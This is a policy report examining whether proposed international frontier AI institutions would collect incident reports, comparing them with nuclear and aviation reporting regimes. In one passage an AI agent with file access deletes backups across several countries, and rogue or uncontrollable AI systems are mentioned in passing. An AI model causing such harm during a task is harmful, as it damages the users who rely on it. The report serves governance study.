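# Incident monitoring in proposals for international frontier AI institutions

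## What an incident reporting function has to specify

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and to the few developers that build them. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks, campaign groups and former world leaders have proposed international institutions to govern it. Some want a scientific commission, others a treaty, and others an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies the peaceful use of nuclear material and handles notifications of nuclear accidents.

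An AI incident, broadly, is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals already report incidents and near misses in their own work to authorities, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes voluntarily. For frontier AI, it is much less clear which of the proposed institutions would receive reports, what developers would have to include in them, and how far anyone has worked this out.

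### The bodies that people have proposed

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, reviews 49 early proposals for new institutions. It excludes plans to rely on national law with effects abroad, apply existing international law, or widen the remit of existing bodies. It also covers 35 institutions that authors often cite as precedents and 24 promising ones that authors rarely cite.

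They sorted this material into seven models by function: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, international joint research, and distribution of benefits or access. Four kinds of body come up again and again in the proposals for frontier AI:

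- A scientific commission would assess the evidence on AI for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. Ho and colleagues, who designed four institutions in all, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a global scientific body, and Mulgan and colleagues a Global AI Observatory.
- A standard-setting organisation would write rules for advanced AI and help states to apply them. Ho and colleagues' Advanced AI Governance Organisation belongs here, and so does the International AI Organization of Trager and colleagues.
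- An inspecting agency would look inside data centres and developers. Altman and colleagues asked for an authority that could inspect systems and require audits. Guest's version would combine on-site inspections with checks built into the chips. PauseAI, a campaign group, and the Elders, a group of former world leaders, each called for an International AI Safety Agency.
- A joint research project would pool money and talent across borders. In Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium it would also hold a monopoly, as the only facility in the world for advanced AI.

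None of the seven models that Maas and Villalobos describe is specifically for incident reporting, but proposals for other kinds of body include parts of it. Mulgan and colleagues put an incident database in a scientific body, and Chesterman gave an enforcement agency the job of early notification in emergencies. Maas and Villalobos found only two AI proposals to discuss under stabilisation and emergency response, the model closest to incident reporting. The type of a body is therefore a poor guide to whether it would deal with incidents, and one has to check each design for that function.

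### Incidents and compliance

Compliance monitoring means checking whether a state or developer follows agreed rules, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would do this by certifying countries whose oversight of AI meets international standards. Other states would raise trade barriers against countries without a certificate. Since a certificate is evidence only about a country's oversight, nobody could learn from it that a particular model had recently caused damage.

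An incident function is a body's assigned task of receiving, recording, analysing or passing on incident reports. One example is the IAEA's Incident Reporting System, a case in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Governments send it reports of events at nuclear power plants, and it shares them so that others can learn from the events.

The IAEA also has a Department of Safeguards, which does the verification. Maas and Villalobos identify it as the most prominent precedent in discussions of monitoring and verification for AI. Someone who calls for an "IAEA for AI" may therefore want inspectors and not have considered incident reports.

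Inspection and incident reporting are not substitutes for each other. Inspectors can catch a breach before it hurts anyone, but they need a rule to check against, whereas incident reports arrive later and need no such rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists among the benefits of "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, that regulators can learn of new sources of risk without having specified the harms in advance. This seems to justify a separate channel for incident reports, since failures of frontier AI are hard to foresee.

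*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) divides incident reporting into tools for collecting information and filing reports, ways to filter out spurious reports, and methods for analysing and responding to the rest. An institution needs more than the collection tools, because with those alone it could receive more reports than it could process.

### What the reporting systems of nine industries have in common

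Wei and Heim, who worked at the research institute RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, studied the choices that anyone setting up an AI incident reporting system has to make. They started with 22 safety-critical industries and kept nine: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. These industries had reporting systems that were well documented, with public information available, took reports from at least two types of party, and were not mainly for emergency response. From the literature on these industries and on AI governance, Wei and Heim identified seven dimensions of system design.

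| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm |
| Actors who submit and receive reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory by law |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous |
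| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties; disclosure to the public or those affected; audit; regulatory action |

The dimensions describe systems that already exist. A drafter of a new institution can turn them into questions, with two additions. Wei and Heim set aside operational detail such as documentation, so neither the deadline for a report nor its content is a dimension of its own. Both matter a great deal if the recipient is supposed to act. A working function then has to answer seven questions:

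1. What counts as an incident?
2. Who reports?
3. To whom?
4. How soon?
5. With what content?
6. Under what compulsion?
7. What does the recipient then do?

Much depends on how an incident is defined, and there was no consensus definition when Wei and Heim wrote. They define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. A dangerous capability that testers find in a model is a hazard, and the public release of that model is a hazardous situation. Wei and Heim call both "issues" rather than incidents. If the model produces a political deepfake and social media platforms remove it before it spreads, that is a near miss.

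Other authors define incidents by their cause, for instance as failures that lead to unintended harm. This tends to exclude deliberate misuse, because the system may work exactly as its user wishes. Others count only events after deployment. This looks like a serious limitation for frontier AI because, as Wei and Heim point out, a model that acts autonomously could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it.

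An institution that collected only reports of disasters would have very little to learn from, which is one reason to include near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. But a loose definition of what to report can also cause problems. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, car manufacturers denied that the defects existed or were related to safety, and one of them later recalled vehicles for the fault in question.

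An international scheme has to specify senders and recipients at two levels, because a developer would normally report to a national authority, through which reports would reach an international institution. The IAEA's Incident Reporting System generally admits only countries that already have a national reporting system, and the national level can pass on only what is of general use. But Wei and Heim (2026), in the conference version of their paper, identified only four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. An international body that relied on national authorities would have had few counterparts at that date, and California is not a state in international law.

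Wei and Heim suggest that phased reporting may suit severe AI incidents. The developer would send a short notice soon after discovery and add the details and the results of its investigation later. This would help because a government may have to respond before anyone understands what a complex model did. An early deadline also limits what the first notice can contain, since the developer can report only what it already knows. The sample form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) shows what a fuller report might include, such as the model's version, its level of autonomy and the suspected contributing factors.

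Mandatory reporting works in some settings. Wei and Heim cite a finding that US laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. But mandates mostly cover severe harm and leave near misses to voluntary systems, which have a mixed record. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA has no power over airlines and removes reporters' names, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Only 23 of some 800 companies joined a similar NASA-run system for American railways.

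Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer to AI, where developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information. Their doubt seems justified, and it applies even more to an international body that can rely only on goodwill.

How the recipient uses incident reports affects whether people submit them. Few existing systems combine the candour required for learning with the power to punish required for accountability. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. A developer may voluntarily report little to an agency that can fine it or halt its training runs. This complicates designs that would combine inspection and incident reporting in one body, though separate channels, as in aviation, may help.

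Wei and Heim's framework is limited because they wrote for an American audience, did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and largely left out security incidents, in which an outsider exploits a weakness in the system. Such incidents are often a concern in frontier AI proposals.

### Silent, named, specified

A design can be graded by how fully it answers these questions. It is *silent* if it has no incident function, *named* if it mentions one without detail, and *specified* if it sets out who reports what, to whom and when. A design that promises only that the new agency "will maintain an incident database" would be graded *named*.

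The grade does not depend on whether reporting is compulsory or how reports are followed up. A channel can open while those points are still in dispute, but nobody can file a report until the design specifies who sends it, what it covers, who receives it and when. The grades measure how precisely a design specifies reporting, not how good the design is. A design can specify every field and still collect no reports, and the railway scheme came close to this. There may also be good reasons for a purely scientific commission to leave incidents to another body. Grading a design as silent requires reading the whole text, because one line in an annex would raise the grade to named.

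### A specified function: the 1986 Convention

International law has had a specified incident reporting function for nuclear accidents for forty years. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. It entered into force on 27 October because the convention required only three states to consent to be bound, and three had done so on the day of adoption (IAEA 1986).

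Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, in the Centre for International Law's text, sets three conditions that together form the trigger. First, an accident must involve a listed kind of facility or activity. The list covers any nuclear reactor wherever located, fuel cycle and waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and the use of radioisotopes in medicine, industry, research and spacecraft. Second, a release of radioactive material must have occurred or be likely. Third, the accident must have caused, or be able to cause, a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

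Because this article uses the words "likely" and "may", a state cannot wait to give notice until the radioactive cloud has crossed the border. But a grave accident whose effects stay inside one country does not trigger the duty. Article 3 permits but does not require states to give notice of other accidents, and the IAEA makes the same distinction between mandatory and voluntary reports in its summary of the Convention.

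The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, the states that are or may be physically affected. This notice covers the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then "promptly" supply further information. The IAEA must forthwith inform the parties, its member states, other states that may be affected and the relevant international organisations, and must pass on the further information to any of them that ask for it.

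Article 7 requires each party to name its competent authorities and a point of contact. These contact points, and one at the IAEA, must be available at all times. This may be the treaty's most useful provision, because a duty to notify immediately is of little use if nobody knows whom to contact.

The further information, under Article 5, comprises:

- the time, exact location where appropriate, and nature of the accident;
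- the facility or activity involved;
- the assumed or established cause, and the likely course of the accident so far as it bears on the release across borders;
- the general characteristics of the release, including as far as practicable its physical and chemical form, quantity, composition and effective height;
- current and forecast weather and water conditions;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
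- protective measures taken or planned outside the site;
- the predicted behaviour of the release over time.

A state has to report only the data "then available" to it and must add to them at appropriate intervals. It may therefore report an assumed cause and correct it later, the phased approach Wei and Heim suggest for AI. Recipients may use the information freely unless the notifying state provided it in confidence. An affected state may ask for more information, and the notifying state must respond promptly as far as is reasonably practicable.

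The Centre for International Law's text answers each of the seven questions, though some of the answers are weak. It requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. It leaves "radiological safety significance" undefined, and the state where the accident happened judges first whether an accident has it. A state that fails to notify faces no fine. Disputes go to negotiation and, after a year, to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both arbitration and the Court when it joins the treaty. Only states have a duty to notify. That duty covers accidents at private companies under their jurisdiction, but the treaty doesn't say how a company must inform its own government.

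A version of the Convention for AI would need a different trigger. Radioactive material travels with wind and water, so a government can estimate which neighbours are at risk. A model available over the internet, or an agent that breaks into computers abroad, might affect almost any country at once, so limiting notification to "transboundary" incidents would exclude very little. The list of what a notification must contain would also need to change, because it is designed to help neighbours protect their populations over the next few days and would do little to help other operators prevent the next accident. The IAEA runs a separate Incident Reporting System for that purpose.

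### How vague the AI proposals are

Maas and Villalobos list the Convention among the promising precedents that writers on AI had not yet taken up. They concluded that "most of the time proposals are vague" and do not develop the specific attributes an institution would need to secure the benefits of AI and limit its risks. They were judging whole institutions and did not check each proposal against a list of incident questions. They also could not cover anything that appeared after 2023. Their conclusion is a reason to expect gaps in the incident functions, but it does not show where those gaps are.

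Wei and Heim coded 30 academic and policy articles that discuss AI incident reporting, most of them from 2023 or earlier, on the seven dimensions. Only three covered all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss the anonymity of reporters, 18 did not specify whether reporting would be mandatory, 14 left out what would happen after a report, and 13 did not identify the sender, the recipient or both. The checklist did not cover deadlines or content. Incident reporting was at least part of the subject of these articles, whereas it is often a side matter in designs for entire institutions, so it would be surprising if those designs were more exact.

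## Agencies that would monitor compliance but not incidents

Some of the best-known proposals for an international AI agency focus on whether developers and governments follow agreed rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists the functions of international governance and then sorts them into institutions. Its authors included academics and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

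Ho and colleagues list eight functions. Four concern science and technology: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. The list does not include collecting incident reports. They say the list is not exhaustive, so they have not rejected the idea, but the omission is surprising because they justify international governance partly by the risk of accidents with global consequences.

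### Ho and colleagues' institutions

The Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science for governments using existing research, but Ho and colleagues worry that there is too little research on the risks of advanced AI. By comparison, they note that the 234 scientists who wrote the latest climate assessment drew on 14,000 papers. To address this shortage, they suggest that the Commission hold conferences and workshops, publish research agendas and write a common conceptual framework. They do not propose a record of what has gone wrong with AI systems, which would also help and which a commission could analyse without inspecting anybody.

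The Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries to meet them and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues define monitoring compliance as conducting audits or evaluations and issuing certificates or licences, so that states and developers adhere to international standards and agreements. The methods they describe become steadily more intrusive:

- States could report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change, or developers could register their training runs.
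- The organisation could check whether a country has adopted good regulations and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. Three international bodies already do this in their own fields: ICAO (the International Civil Aviation Organization) for air travel, IMO (the International Maritime Organization) for shipping, and FATF (the Financial Action Task Force) for controls on money laundering.
- The organisation could detect large data centres and inspect them, which would partly resemble the IAEA's safeguards on nuclear material.

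Governments and developers would supply the information under the lighter methods, while the organisation's own staff would gather it during data centre inspections. Ho and colleagues do not say how often checks would take place or what would prompt them. They warn that agreement becomes harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

All of this information would be about compliance, probably because of the paper's reason for wanting monitoring, which is that it may be necessary where states have an incentive to undercut each other's regulatory commitments. The paper's table of functions and objectives gives monitoring a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk and only a "maybe" for ensuring safe development and use. If the main worry is that another country is cheating, an accident at a developer that follows all the rules isn't relevant.

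Three passages in the paper come close to proposing incident monitoring. One is a footnote that lists protocols for responsible development, including "post-deployment monitoring to identify and respond to unforeseen risks". If an international standard required this, developers would have to look for problems in systems they had already released, but Ho and colleagues do not say that developers should report what they find to anyone else.

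Another footnote describes the research programme of the proposed AI Safety Project, an international laboratory similar to CERN. It lists accident response, system security and monitoring as examples of deployment protocols that researchers could study. This work might produce better methods for handling accidents, but it would not produce reports of particular accidents.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a public-private partnership that develops or acquires advanced AI and shares access to it. Ho and colleagues suggest that it could also use its own AI for protective purposes, including "identifying misuse or failures of deployed systems". It might therefore learn of an incident even if the developer did not disclose it. Ho and colleagues present this role as more speculative, however, and warn that systems capable of it may pose an exceptional risk of misuse. They also do not say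 who would receive the findings or what the recipient should do with them.

On this report's scale, the paper is *silent*, because no institution in it has the task of handling incident reports. The passage on the Collaborative is borderline, and a generous reader might call it *named*, but it describes a use for a technology rather than an institution's task.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a full proposal for checks on jurisdictions. Its International AI Organization (IAIO) would work with national regulators on standards for data centres, AI firms and the regulators themselves. It would then certify countries that had adopted the standards in law and were able to enforce them. Certification would probably involve judging results as well as statutes, as FATF does when it assesses countries against 11 "immediate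 outcomes" in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing.

The information would therefore come mainly from governments, when their country's certificate was reviewed. Developers would deal with their own national regulator. Trager and colleagues favor this arrangement because countries with leading AI companies would be less afraid of losing technical secrets, and because a domestic regulator could respond quickly if a company violated a standard. They also suggest that the IAIO could monitor firms directly as a service to countries that want it, which would let poorer countries share the cost of expertise.

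Certified countries could refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting specialised chips to that country. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan, that the standards for certification could include imposing these bans. A country would then have to help enforce the regime to stay in it.

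Neither the main report's recommendations nor the short summary includes the task of receiving incident reports. The main report describes the IMO as a "crucial central clearinghouse for compliance information", but such a clearinghouse could hold audits of every shipping nation without holding any reports of shipwrecks.

One of the aviation examples shows that a single crash can lead governments to re-examine a country's safety before the next scheduled audit. In 2015 a Metrojet charter flight to St Petersburg crashed in the Sinai desert shortly after leaving Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt, and the United Kingdom then stopped all flights to and from that airport. Trager and colleagues explain that other countries may consider such a decision and make their own, and that ICAO may investigate and suggest how the country could improve. They use the example to illustrate why countries have an incentive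 to comply.

ICAO's approach would probably not carry over to AI without a duty to report incidents. Airliner crashes are widely reported, but a failure of an AI system may be visible only to the developer and a few customers, who may not want to publicise it. An organisation that copied ICAO's audits and relied on the news to learn of AI accidents would probably miss many of them.

### Inspecting developers and chips

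In OpenAI's much shorter *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever expected that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, by which they meant AI dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys a system. Its powers would apply to any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power ("compute").

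The agency would get its information from the developers above this threshold and by tracking their compute and energy use. As a first step, companies could voluntarily adopt some of the measures the agency might later require, and individual countries could then implement them. The post describes no incident function for the agency, so it is *silent* too. This is weak evidence about what the three authors would want, since they gave the whole agency one paragraph.

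Their one argument that bears on incidents is that with an existential risk "we can't just be reactive". If the first serious failure of a superintelligent system might also be the last, an agency that waits for reports of harm offers little protection. This is a good reason to inspect systems in advance, but not to ignore incidents, because smaller failures and near misses may come first and inspectors could learn from them what to look for.

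OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below a capability threshold without licences or audits. If the authority received information only about models above that threshold, it would not learn of a failure in a less capable model, even if the next model above the threshold was likely to fail in the same way.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worked out the inspecting agency in more detail. (The NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) His International AI Agency would develop standards, monitor compliance with them, and promote research and access to AI. It would grow out of existing cooperation in five phases:

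1. National AI safety institutes evaluate the next generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes set up ways to share data and information with each other.
3. Governments work towards common safeguards at international AI summits.
4. Monitoring of compliance with these safeguards begins.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The institutes would share the greatest variety of information in the second phase. Belfield expects them to tell each other, for instance, that a company plans to start training on a certain date. They might also share datasets of potentially dangerous responses to prompts. Wei and Heim would class most such findings as hazards rather than incidents. The same secure channel could easily carry incident reports, but Belfield does not suggest this.

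In the fourth phase, monitors would first check whether companies had published the documents they promised, such as their policies for handling more capable models. They would compare these policies with best practice, domestic regulation and the findings of independent auditors. If a company's policy required a certain level of cybersecurity for a model, the monitors could check whether the company had reached it. When a company released a model, they would also check whether it had notified its government, shared its risk assessments and given outside evaluators access.

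Belfield thought this would be a light burden because he expected a big jump to a new generation of models only every one or two years. That schedule seems reasonable for checks that depend on training runs and releases, but it would be a bad one for monitoring incidents, which can happen whenever people are using a model.

He also proposes to monitor chips remotely. In one version, which he describes for national regulators, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, not what it is computing. This protects trade secrets, but the method cannot detect an incident because a chip running a harmful process looks the same to the auditor as one running a harmless process.

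In the fifth phase, inspectors might visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. IAEA inspectors also interview scientists and employees, who might mention an accident. Belfield calls the IAEA's level of inspection a possible ultimate goal. He notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency was founded, and that companies worry about their secrets.

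Belfield's plan for national regulation provides for problems that appear after release. A diagram caption mentions "deployment oversight for unexpected uses, capabilities and risks". The plan's four steps are risk assessments before training, better security, usage reports with data centre audits, and tests before release. These steps do not specify who would report an unexpected risk or to whom, and none of his five international phases includes incident reports.

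### An incident without a breach

These agencies could miss incidents like the following hypothetical one. Suppose a developer notifies its government of a training run, lets a safety institute evaluate the model, secures the model properly and publishes every policy it promised. Some months after release, it updates a tool that lets the model manage files. The model then deletes backups at companies in six countries. The developer notices, withdraws the update and compensates its customers.

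The developer has not broken any of the standards, and could truthfully tell Ho and colleagues' Governance Organisation so. Its country would keep its IAIO certificate, since neither the law nor the regulator's ability to enforce it has changed. Belfield's agency would find the documents in order and the chips intact. OpenAI's authority could order an audit, but it would first have to learn of a reason for one. Meanwhile, another developer might be about to release a very similar tool.

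These agencies would still catch some incidents. If thieves copied a model, an auditor might discover that the developer had not followed its own security policy. Belfield also wants evaluations during training, which could expose dangerous behaviour before release. But the agencies would miss incidents in which no rule was broken, and they would be too late for violations that do damage before anybody checks.

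The size of the gap depends on how broad the rules are. A very broad rule, such as a duty not to cause serious harm, would make most harmful incidents breaches, although the agency would still have to find out about them. With narrower technical standards, the gap is likely to be large for new kinds of failure. Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow, and observe that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. An organisation whose standards lag behind the technology needs to know where they are failing, and reports of incidents at compliant developers would be one of the best sources of that information.

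If an incident affects only one country, it might be enough for the national regulator to deal with it and for the international agency to check the regulator. In the case of the deleted backups, six regulators would each see part of the problem, and perhaps none would see that the parts belonged together. Trager and colleagues argue for international governance partly because AI accidents and misuse can immediately harm people around the world, which is also a reason to share reports of those accidents.

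### Writing incidents into the rules

A defender of these designs could reply that the gap is easy to close. The self-reporting that Ho and colleagues describe could cover serious incidents as well as training runs. The IAIO could refuse to certify a country unless it required developers to report incidents to a national authority. Belfield's monitors could check incident reports along with the other documents companies must produce.

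This reply is mostly right. A compliance agency could also receive incident reports, and combining the tasks would help because failing to report would be a breach of the rules that auditors could look for. Under a purely voluntary scheme, there is no comparable way to find out what members have left out.

Adding an incident reporting requirement to the standards would not be enough for the IAIO to monitor incidents. A certificate would show that a country has a reporting scheme, but the reports would stay in that country unless states also had a duty to pass them to an international body. Someone would have to define what counts as an incident, what a report contains and how soon it is due. Unlike certification reviews, incident reports would also require the agency to have staff who can respond at any hour, as the 1986 Convention on nuclear accidents requires of its contact points.

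A harder problem is that governments, like developers, would have a reason not to report incidents to an agency that can punish them. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a country that loses its certificate loses trade. Belfield would combine his agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which participating states would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that failed to comply with the agency's safeguards. A serious incident might suggest that a country's oversight is weak, so a government that passed on a report of one would be giving evidence against itself to the body that influences its access to chips or markets.

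The agency could reduce this problem by promising that a country would never lose its certificate because of an incident alone, but would lose it for concealing one. It could also separate the staff who receive incident reports from those who certify countries. It is unclear whether governments would believe this promise, especially if an incident embarrassed them or harmed another country.

Secrecy would also hinder the sharing of incident reports. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to gain access to frontier developers' technology. A useful report of how a model got around its safeguards could contain details that a rival wants. National authorities might therefore remove so much from a report before sharing it that other developers could learn little from it.

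Finally, an incident channel may need more members than a compliance regime. Belfield thinks that an agency of US allies without China is more likely than one with China, and Trager and colleagues accept that a small group of states might have to go first. A small group can work for certification because its members control access to something that others want. An incident channel limited to that group would leave out developers whose systems may fail and countries that those failures may harm. Reporting an accident is also less intrusive for a state than opening its data centres to inspectors, so some countries might agree to report accidents but refuse inspections. This is an argument for a separate agreement on incidents, which countries could join without accepting inspections.

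### What the authors took from the IAEA

The IAEA handles nuclear accidents as well as safeguards, but two designs that cite it provide for inspections and not incident monitoring. Ho and colleagues compare data centre inspections to IAEA safeguards, and they mention the agency's nuclear fuel bank as a precedent for the Collaborative, which might hold powerful technology on behalf of many countries. OpenAI refers to the IAEA and then lists inspections, audits and restrictions. Neither mentions the agency's role in accident notification.

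The omission of incident monitoring is easiest to trace in Belfield's proposal. He lists the IAEA's three main tasks as developing safeguard standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting nuclear research and access. He gives his own agency the same three tasks for AI. His description of the IAEA leaves out accident notification and the Incident Reporting System, so the agency he models on it lacks them too. His use of the word "safeguards" may have contributed. He applies it both to safety rules and to the checks that verify peaceful use, which could give the impression that safeguards already cover accidents.

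The same pattern appears in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and governance. In its part on international institutions, the nuclear models are mainly for safety standards, compliance monitoring, safeguards and verification. Lessons from incident reporting appear in the part on domestic regulation, which cites Ortega (2025). Ortega studied how nuclear power and aviation report and investigate incidents, and recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will treat as reportable.

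This supports the idea that authors borrowed the IAEA's safeguards but not its accident work, but does not prove it. A review of 43 works has to summarize each one briefly, and some of the details it omits may be about incidents. Chesterman's agency, which Hatz lists as drawing on the IAEA, has a role in early notification of emergencies, so not every proposal that drew on the IAEA left out accidents.

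The explanation also does not fit Trager and colleagues, who took their main models from aviation, shipping and finance. They borrowed the audits from these fields too. A simpler explanation for all four designs is that their authors wanted to prevent dangerous development and keep states from undercutting each other, and audits and inspections are the obvious tools for that. None of the authors says they considered collecting incident reports and decided against it.

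Leaving out incident monitoring has made the IAEA analogy look weaker than it is. Hatz collects common criticisms of the analogy, including that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules. These are strong objections to an inspectorate, but they matter less for accident reports, because the developer usually knows that something has gone wrong without an inspector having to discover it. Two of the other criticisms apply to both inspections and accident reports. Private companies run most AI development, so states would need domestic laws to obtain the reports. Governments that disagree about which AI risks are serious will also find it hard to agree on which incidents to report.

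## Clearinghouses and observatories that would collect incident records

The compliance agencies might never have learned of the deleted backups, because the developer broke no rule. A clearinghouse, which gathers reports from many sources and shares them among its members, would have a better chance of learning about them. Several authors have proposed an international body that would do this for AI, sometimes along with other work. Its success would depend on where reports come from, whether developers have to supply them, what the body adds, and who receives the result.

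### Chesterman's agency

The oldest of these designs predates the wave of proposals that began in 2023. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) described a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA) modeled on the IAEA. Its main job would be to uphold a few "red lines" that all states accept, covering autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and AI systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. States would also have to prevent the deployment of AI systems that cannot be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

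The clearinghouse proposal stems from this concern with tracing. Chesterman rejects a register of all AI systems as unworkable at scale, since it might have to include every computer program. He suggests instead that systems could announce themselves or carry a digital signature in their code, with a ban on removing it. Some people would evade these rules, so the regime would also need forensic methods for identifying who is behind a "rogue" system.

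*International AI Institutions* summarizes the agency's role as serving as a clearinghouse, tracing those responsible for rogue AI, and giving early notice of emergencies. Chesterman is more cautious about tracing, which he calls "perhaps impossible", but suggests the agency could still "gather and share information about such systems". Because "such systems" are the rogue ones, the clearinghouse would be narrower than the summary implies. It would probably not cover a commercial product that fails while its developer is openly in charge of it, like the tool that deleted the backups.

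Chesterman's precedent is also narrow. In 1995 the IAEA set up a database of illicit trafficking, which helps investigators trace nuclear material that has escaped regulatory control back to its source. Operators who want to avoid accidents would use the IAEA's separate Incident Reporting System. Chesterman mentions in a footnote that states resisted another IAEA database, of nuclear materials in general. They feared exposing commercial information and being held responsible if terrorists used their material. Governments and AI developers would have much the same reasons to withhold records from an AI clearinghouse.

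The reporting route is clearer for emergencies. States would notify the agency of those that threaten harm across borders, and it would help coordinate the response. Chesterman does not expect states to report willingly, especially if they might not be identified as the source, and he cites the initial silence over Chernobyl. He thinks they are likely to accept duties like those in the 1986 Convention soon after the first true AI emergency, if they have not done so before it. He does not draft these duties or specify a reporting threshold, a deadline or what a report must contain.

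He argues that existing international law already requires states to exercise due diligence to prevent AI systems from causing harm across borders, and to notify states that might be affected if the threat materialises. This is a weak basis for incident monitoring because, as under the 1986 Convention, the obligation falls only on states.

Chesterman's paper proposes that each country appoint an AI Ombudsperson, an independent official who could take complaints, open inquiries without a complaint, and demand documents, including privileged ones. These officials would learn a good deal about AI failures and could be a source of reports from inside companies, but the paper does not instruct them to pass any of this information to the international agency. If it did, the clearinghouse would have a source of reports in every member state. As written, the paper names a clearinghouse but does not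 specify who would report to it.

Chesterman and Hall (2026) returned to the idea in a newspaper article, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Their IAIA would support common standards for testing, evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting, and would provide a "trusted forum for sharing frontier-risk information". It would not license every model. The proposal is broader than the 2021 clearinghouse because it is not limited to rogue systems. Common standards would also make reports from different countries comparable. However, an agency can support reporting standards without receiving any reports. Chesterman and Hall do not say who would report, or whether the forum would be open to companies as well as governments, so the newer version also counts as *named*.

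### The Global AI Observatory

Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, gave incident records a much more prominent place. Their model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), though they want the observatory to work far faster. Scientists would do most of the work, and governments would decide what to do with it. The observatory would have six activities:

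1. a global, standardised database of incident reports;
2. a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic impact;
3. shared data on spending, geography and uses of AI;
4. working groups on the effects of AI in areas such as jobs, education and healthcare;
5. options for regulation, including model laws that countries could adapt;
6. an annual report on the state of AI.

The database would focus on "critical interactions between AI systems and the real world". Mulgan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps someone create a dangerous pathogen. An entry would describe the incident and its consequences, the system's purpose and use cases, and metadata about how the developer trained and evaluated it. This list begins to specify what a report should contain, which Chesterman leaves entirely open. But Mulgan and colleagues do not define an incident or set a severity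 threshold or a deadline.

It is also unclear who would fill in the entries. The observatory as a whole would take contributions from "thousands of scientists and citizens", and experts nominated by its members would work on its assessments, but developers would have no duty to supply anything. A user can report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but will rarely know how the company trained the model or which tests it passed. The fields Mulgan and colleagues chose for this information would often stay blank unless the developer cooperated, though they may be the most useful for preventing a repeat.

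Mulgan and colleagues suggest that the observatory could get around unwilling developers by introducing whistleblowing methods like the US government's, which offer employees generous incentives to report harmful or illegal actions. This might bring in reports of events that a company would rather hide. The methods would be hard to copy, though, because the best-known American schemes pay informants a share of the penalties that the government recovers. An observatory that imposes no penalties would need another source of money. It would also have to rely on national law to protect employees from dismissal or lawsuits.

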